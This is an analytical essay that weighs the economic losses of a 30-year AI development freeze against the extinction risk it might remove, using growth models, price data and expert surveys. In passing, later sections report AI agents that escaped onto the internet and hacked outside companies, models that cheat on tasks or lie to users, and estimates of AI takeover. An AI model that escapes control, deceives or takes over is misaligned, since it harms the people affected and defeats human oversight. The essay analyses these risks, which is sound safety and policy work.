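Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) gives one of the lowest forecasts. It estimates the rise in total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital) by multiplying the share of tasks AI affects by the average cost saving on each. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and got a result ten times as large. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller model of the American economy to 2030 and gives three scenarios without assigning them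 probabilities. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs side by side.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues, "substantial" | Korinek and colleagues, "extreme" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those for which firms use AI | 23% | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving per task (logarithmic in the last two columns) | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
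| Labour's share of the value | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% |
| Productivity gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |
| Gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

Acemoglu's gain is the product of the first four entries (0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066). An MIT Sloan article puts his corresponding GDP estimate at about 1 per cent over ten years.

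A freeze would take away almost none of this gain. Acemoglu based the 27 per cent saving on experiments with writers and customer-service workers, who used AI tools that existed by early 2023. A freeze would affect the 23 per cent more, because it comes from a study of which visual tasks computers could do more cheaply than people, and that share should rise as AI gets cheaper. If it rose to the 50 per cent that Aghion and Bunel assume, and Acemoglu's other inputs stayed the same, the gain would be 1.4 per cent instead of 0.66.

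Banks and consultants expected much more. *Daron Acemoglu expects only a tiny macroeconomic impact of AI* (2025) quotes a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast of a 7 per cent rise in world GDP, worth about $7 trillion. For the United States, that forecast implied about 1.5 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth each year. McKinsey's estimate was $17.1 to $25.6 trillion a year. Goldman's economists assumed that AI could handle tasks of up to middling difficulty, a level that the models of 2026 may already exceed. If so, much of the gain Goldman forecast now depends on firms adopting AI, which they could keep doing under a freeze.

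The "substantial" scenario allows a rough split between the gains from adoption and those from further progress. Suppose that under a freeze the tasks AI could affect remained 20 per cent of the economy, as in the "modest" scenario, instead of growing to 30, but firms still came to use AI for 40 per cent of them. By the simple formula, the productivity gain would be 2.2 per cent instead of 3.2, a loss of one-third. If the saving per task also stayed at the modest scenario's 0.30, the gain would be 1.4 per cent, a loss of 56 per cent.

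The same fractions of Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points give a loss of 0.23 to 0.38 points of growth a year. The 30-year example uses 0.3. That figure could be too low, because firms also invest more when AI makes investment more profitable. In the substantial scenario, productivity rises by 3.1 per cent but GDP rises by 8.3 per cent. The 0.3 figure could also be too high, because Aghion and Bunel forecast only ten years and the example assumes the same annual loss for 30.

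### Models in which growth takes off

Some models give far larger numbers because they treat AI as a new supply of workers. In Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, the economy grows, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth in this model can exceed 20 per cent a year once AI can do 30 per cent of tasks. They then assumed, more cautiously, that investors are unsure how far automation will go, developers capture only part of the value of their research, and displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. Under these assumptions, growth was still 12 per cent a year when AI could do 40 per cent of tasks.

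Potlogea and Ho advise against treating these results as forecasts. With its default settings, the model gave growth of 23 per cent for 2027, which they called extremely unlikely, and implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. It also lets software replace people in physical work without the delay of building robots. But it leaves out AI's effect on other technologies, which would raise growth.

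A freeze would eliminate almost all of this acceleration. The model's users can simulate a freeze directly by capping software and hardware efficiency and limiting the size of training runs. With efficiency fixed, companies could still build more chips and run more copies of old models, but there would be few new kinds of work that AI could do.

Economists who doubt such forecasts usually point to bottlenecks. Even if an architect's drawings took a minute instead of a month, the house would still need builders. Korinek and colleagues represent this with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which means that abundance in one task does little to make up for scarcity in another. Suppose AI did 30 per cent of all work in unlimited amounts at no cost. With that elasticity, and labour as the only other input, output would rise by 43 per cent if the displaced workers stayed idle (1 / 0.7) and would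 roughly double if they all moved to the remaining work (1 / 0.7²). Output would then stop rising until AI could do other kinds of work. People who agree on the bottleneck can still expect very different growth rates, because a doubling spread over 40 years adds 1.7 per cent a year, while a doubling in four years adds 19 per cent.

Growth could be faster still if AI took over research. Suppose the first doubling of technology takes ten years, and the resulting improvement in AI makes each later doubling 20 per cent quicker than the one before. The doublings then take 10, 8, 6.4 years and so on, and never add up to more than 50 years, however many there are. Economists call this a singularity. Physical limits would stop the acceleration in the real economy long before that point, but growth might be extraordinary for a while.

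*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds preliminary evidence that automated AI research could compress years of progress into months. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) surveys the economic models and finds that in most of them, research steps that are hard to automate limit growth, although in one recent model automation can overcome this limit if it advances fast enough. Korinek and colleagues find that automated research adds well under 1 per cent to labour productivity by 2030, even in their extreme scenario, because laboratories still need physical work. They call this a lower bound because their model omits some of the feedback from research to automation.

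In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's abilities are exploding but consider annual growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies, which now grow at about 2 per cent. For growth to reach double digits, automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, people would have to keep spending on the things it makes cheap instead of on care, land or live music, and the additional output would have to find buyers. Moll and Imas recommend starting from income levels instead of growth rates. Someone who expects people to be twice as rich in 15 years is predicting annual growth of 4.7 per cent, while growth of 16.6 per cent would make them ten times as rich by then and a hundred times as rich in 30 years.

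The freeze would prevent nearly all of the gain in any of the explosive-growth models, because that growth depends on the research the freeze bans. An estimate that includes this loss must also include the danger from the systems that would produce the growth, as with Amodei's medical forecast.

### What users lose when prices stop falling

Falling prices are a more direct measure of what users would lose. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

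Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Competition would still remove that premium under a freeze, so users would lose less than the full 13-fold fall. Gundlach and colleagues attributed a roughly threefold fall a year to better algorithms. They also cite other studies of AI prices, with estimates from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year depending on the test.

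Each further fall in the price of AI saves users less on what they already do with it, so a 13-fold fall in price should not be counted as a 13-fold benefit. Suppose users spend $100 billion a year on AI. After a 13-fold fall, the same use costs $8 billion, so they save $92 billion. Another 13-fold fall saves them only $7 billion more. Any larger benefit has to come from things people did not do with AI at the old price, such as checking every contract instead of only the biggest ones.

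Economists can include these new uses by adding up how much people would have paid for each one beyond its price. If a 1 per cent lower price leads to about 1 per cent more use (an elasticity of 1), the total benefit is the original spending multiplied by the natural logarithm of the factor by which the price falls. For a 13-fold fall that is $100 billion × ln 13, or about $256 billion a year, which is 0.2 per cent of the world's roughly $120 trillion output. For a threefold fall it is $110 billion, or 0.09 per cent. Each further year without the price fall would cost users the same amount again. The annual loss of growth is therefore between 0.09 and 0.2 percentage points, somewhat below the example's 0.3. This estimate includes only cheaper versions of what AI can already do, and under a freeze people would also miss out on abilities that no 2026 model has at any price.

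The price of a test answer may be a poor guide to the price of finished work, which includes the cost of failed attempts and of an employee's time to check the result. Nils Lehr, commenting on the article by Roodman and Bye, also pointed out that investors let AI companies sell at a loss. Part of the fall in prices may therefore reflect a subsidy that would have ended anyway.

### The pace of adoption

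A cheaper or more capable model raises output only once people reorganise their work around it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that how fast society changes will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended work. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention.

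The American evidence fits this view so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026) find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on jobs and total productivity still look small. Firms would therefore have years of gains still to make from the models of 2026.

Slow adoption would postpone the damage from a freeze. If each advance takes ten years to affect output, the freeze causes no loss until 2037. Discounted at 3 per cent, the example's loss by the end of 2056 then falls from about 0.8 to 0.3 of a year's output. But the losses would also continue after the freeze ends, and the following decade would add nearly another 0.3.

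The argument that adoption alone would deliver most of the benefit is weaker over 30 years. The usual example of slow adoption is American factories, which began to install electric motors in the 1880s but saw their largest productivity gains in the 1920s. Motors and electricity improved greatly in the meantime, which is partly why later factories adopted them. Carollo and colleagues list wide use, related inventions and continued improvement in the core technology as the three marks of a general-purpose technology, and a frozen technology would lack the last of these.

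Kapoor and colleagues also want institutions to change faster, for example by making drug testing more efficient. If governments achieved this, better AI would be worth more, so a freeze would cost more.

### Investment, debt and share prices

Some losses would be immediate, because investors have already paid for progress that a freeze would cancel. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

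Much of this equipment would keep some value, since companies could use it to run existing models. Chips might stay useful for longer, because no better chips would replace them. But a company that built a data centre to train and serve much better models would have far more capacity than it needed. Suppose the world had 50 gigawatts of such data centres, built for $1.9 trillion, and the freeze halved their value. The loss would be $950 billion, or 0.8 per cent of a year's world output.

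Share prices would fall by much more, but most of that fall should not go into the total. A share price is an estimate of future profits. If a company is worth $1 trillion and $600 billion of that depends on AI that the freeze forbids, shareholders lose $600 billion when the freeze takes effect. The missing profits are already part of the lower output in a growth model's later years, so adding the shareholders' loss would count them twice. Most of the write-down on data centres would be double-counted too. The write-down is mainly useful for estimating the sudden loss in the first years, which a growth model leaves out if its output gap starts from zero.

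Debt could make the first years of the freeze worse for people who have nothing to do with AI. If AI companies and data-centre owners could not repay their loans, banks and funds would have less to lend to everyone else. A slump that kept world output 4 per cent below its normal path for three years, roughly the scale of the 2008 financial crisis, would cost about 12 per cent of one year's output. That is about one-sixth of the central estimate for the cost of the whole freeze. Governments could reduce the loss from a slump by announcing the freeze well in advance or by supporting lenders.

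A freeze would also bring some economic relief. Carollo and colleagues find that the data-centre boom has pushed up the price of inputs such as memory chips. Those prices would fall, and the engineers, electricity and money now going into ever larger AI projects would become available for other things. A new data centre adds to GDP in the year when workers build it, even if nobody ever benefits from it, so lost consumption measures the harm better than lost GDP.

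### Jobs and wages

A freeze might also protect people from losing their jobs too quickly. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports projected unemployment in 2030 of 4.6 per cent in the substantial scenario and nearly 12 per cent in the extreme one. In that extreme scenario, almost one in five office and professional workers is unemployed, and pay in those jobs is 11.5 per cent lower than it would have been without AI. Pay in other jobs, such as nursing and construction, is 34 per cent higher.

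The scenario's GDP already leaves out the wages that unemployed workers fail to earn, so adding the value of "jobs saved" to the freeze's benefits would count those wages twice. The distress of unemployment and the unequal division of the gains remain to be counted.

The gains are divided very unequally in the short run. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a summary of the same model, puts American GDP in 2030 at $44.4 trillion in the extreme scenario, with workers receiving 45.2 per cent. Without AI, GDP would be about $33.5 trillion and workers would receive 60 per cent. Workers' total income is about $20.1 trillion in both cases, so the whole gain of nearly $11 trillion goes to the owners of capital. Someone who cared only about that total could conclude that preventing the extreme scenario would cost workers nothing by 2030. In the substantial scenario, workers receive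 about a tenth of a $2.8 trillion gain.

That conclusion would not hold for a 30-year freeze. In standard models, firms eventually build enough new capital to compete away the extra profits, and the gains go to wages. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, before this happens. They also assume that displaced workers earn the full wage of their new occupation as soon as they find a job, which understates the harm of fast change. A freeze would help workers most if governments used the time to improve retraining and income support, but they could do that without a freeze.

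### The 30-year example in output

In the central case, the broad freeze lowers world growth by 0.3 percentage points a year from 2027 to 2056. Output is 0.3 per cent below the baseline in the first year and 8.6 per cent below it in the thirtieth (1 − 0.997^30). To compare losses in different years, economists discount later ones. With a discount rate of *r*, the total in years of output is

L = Σ (1 − 0.997^t) / (1 + r)^t, for *t* from 1 to 30

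At 3 per cent, L is 0.76, so the freeze costs about 0.8 of a year's output. With world output at $120 trillion, that is roughly $90 trillion, or $11,000 for each person alive today.

The 3 per cent discount rate here applies to each loss as a share of that year's output. Discounting dollars at 3 per cent gives a higher total, because a 1 per cent loss in 2056 is a larger sum than a 1 per cent loss in 2027. If the world economy grows by 3 per cent a year, growth cancels the discount and the loss is 1.4 years of today's output. Working with shares makes sense if losing 1 per cent of income hurts rich and poor people equally. The discount rate then reflects only how much less a loss matters because it comes later, and many philosophers think it should be close to zero. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change used 0.1 per cent, which would give a loss of 1.3 years.

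What happens after 2056 can matter even more. The table shows the total loss, in years of output, if the gap vanishes when the freeze ends, closes steadily over 20 years, or never closes.

| Discount rate | Gap vanishes in 2057 | Gap closes over 20 years | Gap never closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.4 | 2.2 | No limit |
| 1% | 1.1 | 1.7 | 7.5 |
| 3% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

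The first column is too optimistic, because researchers could not develop decades of missing methods immediately and firms would need time to adopt them. The last column is probably too pessimistic, because researchers in 2057 would have far more chips than researchers in 2026, and ideas that were hard to find the first time might be easy by then. A steady recovery over 20 years seems the most plausible of the three and raises the central loss from 0.8 to 1.0 years.

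The choice of growth forecast has an even larger effect. The next table keeps the discount rate at 3 per cent and excludes losses after 2056.

| Growth lost to the freeze | Where the figure comes from | Loss in years of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 points a year | The whole of Acemoglu's estimate | 0.2 |
| 0.3 points | Central case | 0.8 |
| 0.75 points | Half of Goldman Sachs's American forecast | 1.8 |
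| 2 points | Most of the rise that Moll and Imas expect in advanced economies | 4.4 |
| 7 points, from 2042 | Growth of 10 per cent instead of 3, after a slow start | 2.8 |
| 7 points, from 2027 | Growth of 10 per cent instead of 3 throughout | 10 |

With 10 per cent annual growth from the start, the baseline world would be 17 times as rich as today after 30 years, while the frozen world would be 2.4 times as rich. Measured as a share of output, the loss looks modest even in this case, because the total could not exceed 19.6 years even if the freeze destroyed everything. Measured in dollars and discounted at 6 per cent, the loss would be about 36 years of today's output. The two methods nearly agree in the central case. They disagree only when the baseline becomes extremely rich, and the size of the loss then depends on how much its last few trillion dollars are worth to people.

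Narrowing the freeze would reduce the economic loss less than it would reduce the loss of life. Most of the expected gain in output comes from general-purpose models that do office work, and both the narrow and the full freeze would stop those models from improving. If application-specific research accounted for a fifth of the lost growth, the narrow freeze would cost 0.6 of a year's output instead of 0.8.

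The value of longer lives comes on top of these figures. Before discounting, the central loss of output is about $160 trillion. The smaller of the two medical cases adds $22 trillion at the lower value per life-year and $140 trillion at the higher one, minus any part of those sums that is lost earnings.

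## How much extinction risk the freeze would remove

Supporters of a freeze accept the lost output and the early deaths because they expect it to make human extinction less likely. The benefit of a freeze is only the part of the danger that it removes, though supporters often argue from the size of the whole danger. If AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction and the freeze only delays the day somebody builds it, the chance could still be 10 per cent in 2057.

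### The reduction as a sum

A freeze either holds for its planned length or fails early. The fall in extinction risk is therefore

Reduction = N − p × H − (1 − p) × F

where N is the risk with no freeze, H is the risk if the freeze holds and developers build superintelligence after it ends, F is the risk if the freeze fails, and p is the probability that it holds.

Suppose the extinction risk without a freeze, N, is 10 per cent, the freeze has a 60 per cent chance of holding, and three decades of preparation would halve the risk to 5 per cent. If the freeze fails, the risk goes back to 10 per cent. The freeze would then reduce the expected risk by 0.6 × 5, or 3 percentage points.

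All three risks have to cover the same outcome over the same period. If that period stopped at the end of 2056, almost any freeze would look successful, because H would leave out the risk from AI that people build afterwards. Extending the period to 2100 avoids most of this error.

N also depends on what people would do about the danger without a freeze. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers and governments can change the odds of an AI disaster, so the odds are not fixed like those of a dice roll. They may well do so. The median expert in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. N should therefore be lower than the risk from an unregulated race.

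The longer the freeze has to last, the less likely it is to hold, and the probability falls quickly. For a 60 per cent chance of lasting 30 years, the chance of collapse in any year can be only 1.7 per cent. If it were 5 per cent, the freeze would have a 21 per cent chance of lasting 30 years.

The losses calculated so far assume that every government complies, so they should be compared with the risk reduction at p = 1, which is 5 points. Allowing for failure lowers the expected loss as well as the risk reduction. If the freeze collapsed after ten years, the loss by then would be about 0.13 of a year's output, compared with 0.76 over the full 30 years. If the chance of such a collapse is 40 per cent, the expected loss falls by about a third, to 0.5 of a year's output, and the risk reduction falls by two-fifths, from 5 points to 3.

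### Estimates of the risk without a freeze

The best-known estimates of N come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), in which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They asked all respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, and to divide 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5 per cent, and 38 per cent of respondents gave it at least 10 per cent. Each respondent also answered one of three more direct questions about extinction. The table compares these answers with those of other groups.

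| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming AI that outperforms people at everything | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same outcome because people cannot control AI | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same outcome within 100 years | 5% |
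| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Audience at a Harvard event | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% |

The wording of the question affects the answers. Researchers gave a higher median probability for extinction through loss of control than for extinction from AI by any route, although an outcome can't be less likely than one of the ways it might happen. Different people answered the two questions, but each group had more than 600 members, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference.

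Only 15 per cent of the researchers invited took part, so critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to respond. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median of 5 per cent. This makes bias from worried respondents a poor explanation for the result. But many of the answers therefore came from people without a developed view, and Grace recommends treating the answers as rough estimates.

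The answers depend even more on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the Harvard audience's very high answers partly to self-selection and partly to the addition of the word "unimpeded" to the question. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests, gave less than a tenth of the researchers' figure, but they were judging literal extinction by a fixed date, while the researchers also counted permanent disempowerment.

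AI systems could be much more likely to take control of the world than to cause human extinction. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses that such a takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. On that guess, a 10 per cent chance of takeover implies a 2.5 per cent chance of extinction, though many people would consider a permanent loss of control nearly as bad.

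Agreement among AI models adds little evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to the question about extinction or disempowerment. The middle 90 per cent of their answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a much narrower range than among human experts. But the models learned from much of the same text, including articles about the earlier surveys, so their answers are far from independent.

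Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain about extinction, which puts N far above any of these medians. If there were an 80 per cent chance that someone would build superintelligence with current techniques without a freeze, and a 95 per cent chance that extinction would follow, N would be 76 per cent.

The 30-year example uses 10 per cent. Scher and colleagues treat that figure as enough to justify a halt, so the example tests their argument by their own standard. The figure is also higher than most of the survey medians, which favours the freeze.

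### Why the surveys do not measure a freeze

None of these surveys included a question about what a freeze would do. The closest is the 2026 expert panel, whose members estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 in two futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and the median estimate was 2 per cent. In the rapid one, AI in 2030 matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work, and the median estimate was 10 per cent.

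That 8-point gap is in the risk of catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, most of which would leave survivors. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts thought such a catastrophe was four times as likely as extinction (12 per cent versus 3 per cent). Dividing the 8 points by four gives about 2 points of extinction risk.

Even this is only a rough guide. If AI progresses slowly because it is hard to build, it would probably stay less dangerous for a long time. A freeze, by contrast, would hold back technology people could have built, and they might build it quickly once the law allowed it. The slow future also describes AI only up to 2030, whereas the example freeze lasts until the end of 2056.

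Researchers do not agree that slower progress would be safer. When Grace and colleagues asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 per cent chose slower progress, including 5 per cent who chose much slower, while 27 per cent chose the current speed and 39 per cent something faster. A median estimate of 5 per cent for extinction risk therefore does not show that researchers support a freeze.

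### Evidence from current models

Studies of the most capable models give more direct evidence, though about the current danger and not the danger from superintelligence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

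Their review was fairly brief and relied on the company's internal report. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), used much more non-public data. METR also judged the risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

These findings support a freeze more than readers might expect from the word "low". If limited ability is the main thing keeping people safe, stopping its growth would preserve a protection that further growth would remove. But the reviews don't cover whether safeguards would be better in 2057, which determines H.

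Recent incidents support the same conclusion. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's systems onto the internet in May 2026, and others that began hacking outside companies in July. Developers evidently cannot reliably control their present agents, but estimates of how likely more capable agents would be to kill everyone still rest on theory. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says the science of losing control of AI is at an early stage and thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

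### What the research ban adds to the cap

A compute cap alone would weaken as methods improved. If efficiency tripled every year, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP in ten years (10^24 / 3^10).

The cap would last longer against AI that nobody can build yet. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, but suppose, as an illustration, that it would take 10^28 FLOP with the methods of 2026. The largest legal training run would at first be 10,000 times too small, but with efficiency tripling each year, it would be large enough after 8.4 years.

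The human brain gives some reason to think 10^24 FLOP could eventually be enough for human-level AI. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in a 2020 report that 10^15 operations a second are probably enough to match what a brain does. Thirty years at that rate comes to about 10^24 operations, the same as the proposed cap. Carlsmith's estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, and the total leaves out evolution, which produced much of the brain's ability before it began to learn. Still, the comparison suggests a cap at this level could not prevent human-level AI forever if methods kept improving.

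To separate the ban's contribution from the cap's, suppose that waiting lowers the risk from 10 per cent to 5 over 30 years, by the same fraction each year. Suppose also that without either measure developers would reach 10^28 FLOP almost at once. If efficiency tripled each year, the cap alone would delay them by 8.4 years and lower the risk to 8.2 per cent. The ban would account for the other 3.2 percentage points of the reduction.

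Efficiency may improve more slowly under a cap, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest past gains grew with the size of the training run. The last column of the table shows how the central 21-year delay shrinks in proportion as efficiency research slows.

| Yearly efficiency gain under the cap | Years until a legal run is large enough | Risk the ban removes beyond the cap | Delay to AI that the ban adds by the end of 2056 |
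|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8.4 | 3.2 points | 21 years |
| 1.73-fold | 16.8 | 1.8 points | 10.5 years |
| 1.5-fold | 22.7 | 0.9 points | 7.7 years |
| 1.3-fold | 35 | None | 5 years |

If new methods improve small training runs only a little, the ban removes less risk and also delays useful AI less. If the yearly gain is below about 1.36-fold, the cap would last the whole 30 years without the ban, so the ban would remove no risk but would still delay useful AI.

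Supporters can answer that nobody will know in advance which row is right. A single discovery could also move the world from the bottom row to the top, and a ban insures against that. Someone who thought the four rows equally likely would attribute about 1.5 of the package's 5 points to the ban.

The ban also raises p by making the cap easier to enforce. The restrictions on better chips help only in this way, since a FLOP counts the same towards the cap on a new chip as on an old one.

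A narrow freeze could give nearly as much protection as a broad one. Suppose that methods from drug discovery and climate modelling spread to general-purpose AI and made it 10% more efficient each year. After 30 years the total gain would be about 17-fold, far short of the 10,000-fold gain in the example. The narrow freeze would fail only if much larger gains spread, as might happen if one specialised method proved as widely useful as the transformer.

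### How decades of waiting could make AI safer

The main hope is that a freeze would give alignment research time to catch up. Scher and colleagues argue that it is far behind because developers do not write an AI system's goals into it. Training sets billions of parameters, and nobody can tell from them with certainty why the system made a choice or how it will behave in a new situation. Users can still trick leading models into breaking their rules, and some models cheat on tasks or lie to users despite their developers' efforts. Controlling a superintelligence would presumably be harder, and people might not survive a first failure.

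Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, agrees that alignment work will take many years, even with help from AI. Amodei wants to slow AI down but considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He suggests, among other measures, that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. If alignment needs decades, measures of that size will not provide enough time.

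Better researchers could also lower H, as Yudkowsky and Soares hope. But if those researchers have to come from genetically enhanced embryos, most of the benefit would arrive after the 30-year freeze ended.

Better institutions may be a more realistic gain. Companies now hurry partly because they expect a rival to build superintelligence if they don't. Scher and colleagues suggest that the halt might end with a single, globally monitored project, whose staff could stop if something looked wrong because no rival would overtake them. That would lower the risk even if alignment remained hard, provided governments kept cooperating once AI became valuable again.

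### Why waiting might not help

Safety researchers learn by studying AI systems, and a freeze would limit them to systems like those of 2026. They would have plenty to do at first, because nobody understands those systems well. But some problems may appear only in more capable systems. Researchers might spend 20 years perfecting methods for language models and then find that the AI of the 2060s works differently.

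The research ban could also stop safety work directly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly, began partly as an alignment technique. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. Officials enforcing a broad freeze would have regarded this as a large efficiency gain, and the drafts' exemption for safety evaluations would not have covered a new training method.

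A failed freeze could leave the world worse off than no freeze, which would make F higher than N. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built an enormous weapons programme. The proposed freeze would have many inspections, which that treaty lacked, but a government that broke the freeze would still have reason to work in secret and in a hurry, with few outsiders able to check its system. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might one day have to choose between letting a covert project go ahead and abandoning the agreement so that they can build superintelligence themselves.

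A successful freeze could also end badly, with a sudden jump in the computation used for training. Factories would keep making chips, and a data centre with the equivalent of a million H100s could complete the largest legal run in 17 minutes. If the cap ended overnight, the same data centre could train for 100 days and use more than 8,000 times as much computation as any run during the freeze. Governments could avoid this by raising the cap gradually. Tripling it every year would spread the increase over about eight years. The research ban would also make the end of the freeze less dangerous, because under a cap alone, better methods would accumulate along with the chips.

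Finally, AI might have protected people from other dangers. Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over the next century, or roughly 1 per cent over 30 years. If better AI would have halved that risk, for example by speeding up vaccine development, losing that protection would offset half a percentage point of the freeze's 5-point reduction in extinction risk.

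But better AI could also help someone design a pathogen. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's answers suggest that experts expect AI to give little net protection against other dangers. For rapid AI progress, the median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15 per cent, including 10 points from AI. For slow progress, AI contributed 2 points, about 30 per cent of the total. Subtracting AI's part leaves roughly 5 per cent for other dangers in both cases, though subtracting medians is imprecise.

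### Five years or thirty

People who agree on the danger can still disagree about how much a pause would reduce it. Greenblatt thinks a well-timed pause of about five years could at least halve the risk, because it would greatly increase the total amount of safety work. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize (not the MIRI researcher with the same surname), doubts that even a long, well-timed delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount.

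Barnett gave several reasons in 2023. GPT-4 already seemed to understand ordinary morality about as well as most adults, companies have a commercial motive to make AI kind and patient, and governments were likely to regulate it anyway. Barnett also thought the arguments for catastrophe relied too little on evidence about real systems. The escapes and hacking of 2026 weaken the claim that ordinary commercial training is enough, because the agents involved came from companies with strong reasons to prevent such behaviour. These incidents do not refute Barnett's view of delay, since companies might fix the problem just as well without a delay.

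Even if Greenblatt is right, a 30-year freeze may not be better than a five-year one. If the first five years lower the risk from 10 per cent to 5, the next 25 can remove at most another 5 points. Those later years would also do nearly all the damage. Because the loss to science grows with the square of the freeze's length, a five-year freeze would sacrifice about one thirty-sixth as much discovery as a 30-year one. The output lost during the freeze would be about one-nineteenth as large. Greenblatt also has in mind a pause timed for when it would help safety most, while the freeze in the example starts on a fixed date.

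Scher and colleagues answer that leaders could end a long freeze early. This depends on governments lifting such bans once they are no longer needed, and their record is mixed. Biologists paused some experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed within a few years under new safety rules. Germany's three-month moratorium on its older nuclear plants, announced in 2011, became part of a complete phase-out. Barnett expects an AI pause to become lasting, as Germany's did, because no one can prove that a new system is safe.

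### The range for the 30-year example

The formula gives very different results for people with different views. Every input in the table is a judgement, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

| Assumptions | N | p | H | F | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central case, full compliance | 10 | 1 | 5 | – | 5 |
| Central case, 40% chance of failure | 10 | 0.6 | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| Superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk | 0.38 | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.1 |
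| Waiting hardly helps | 10 | 0.6 | 9.5 | 10 | 0.3 |
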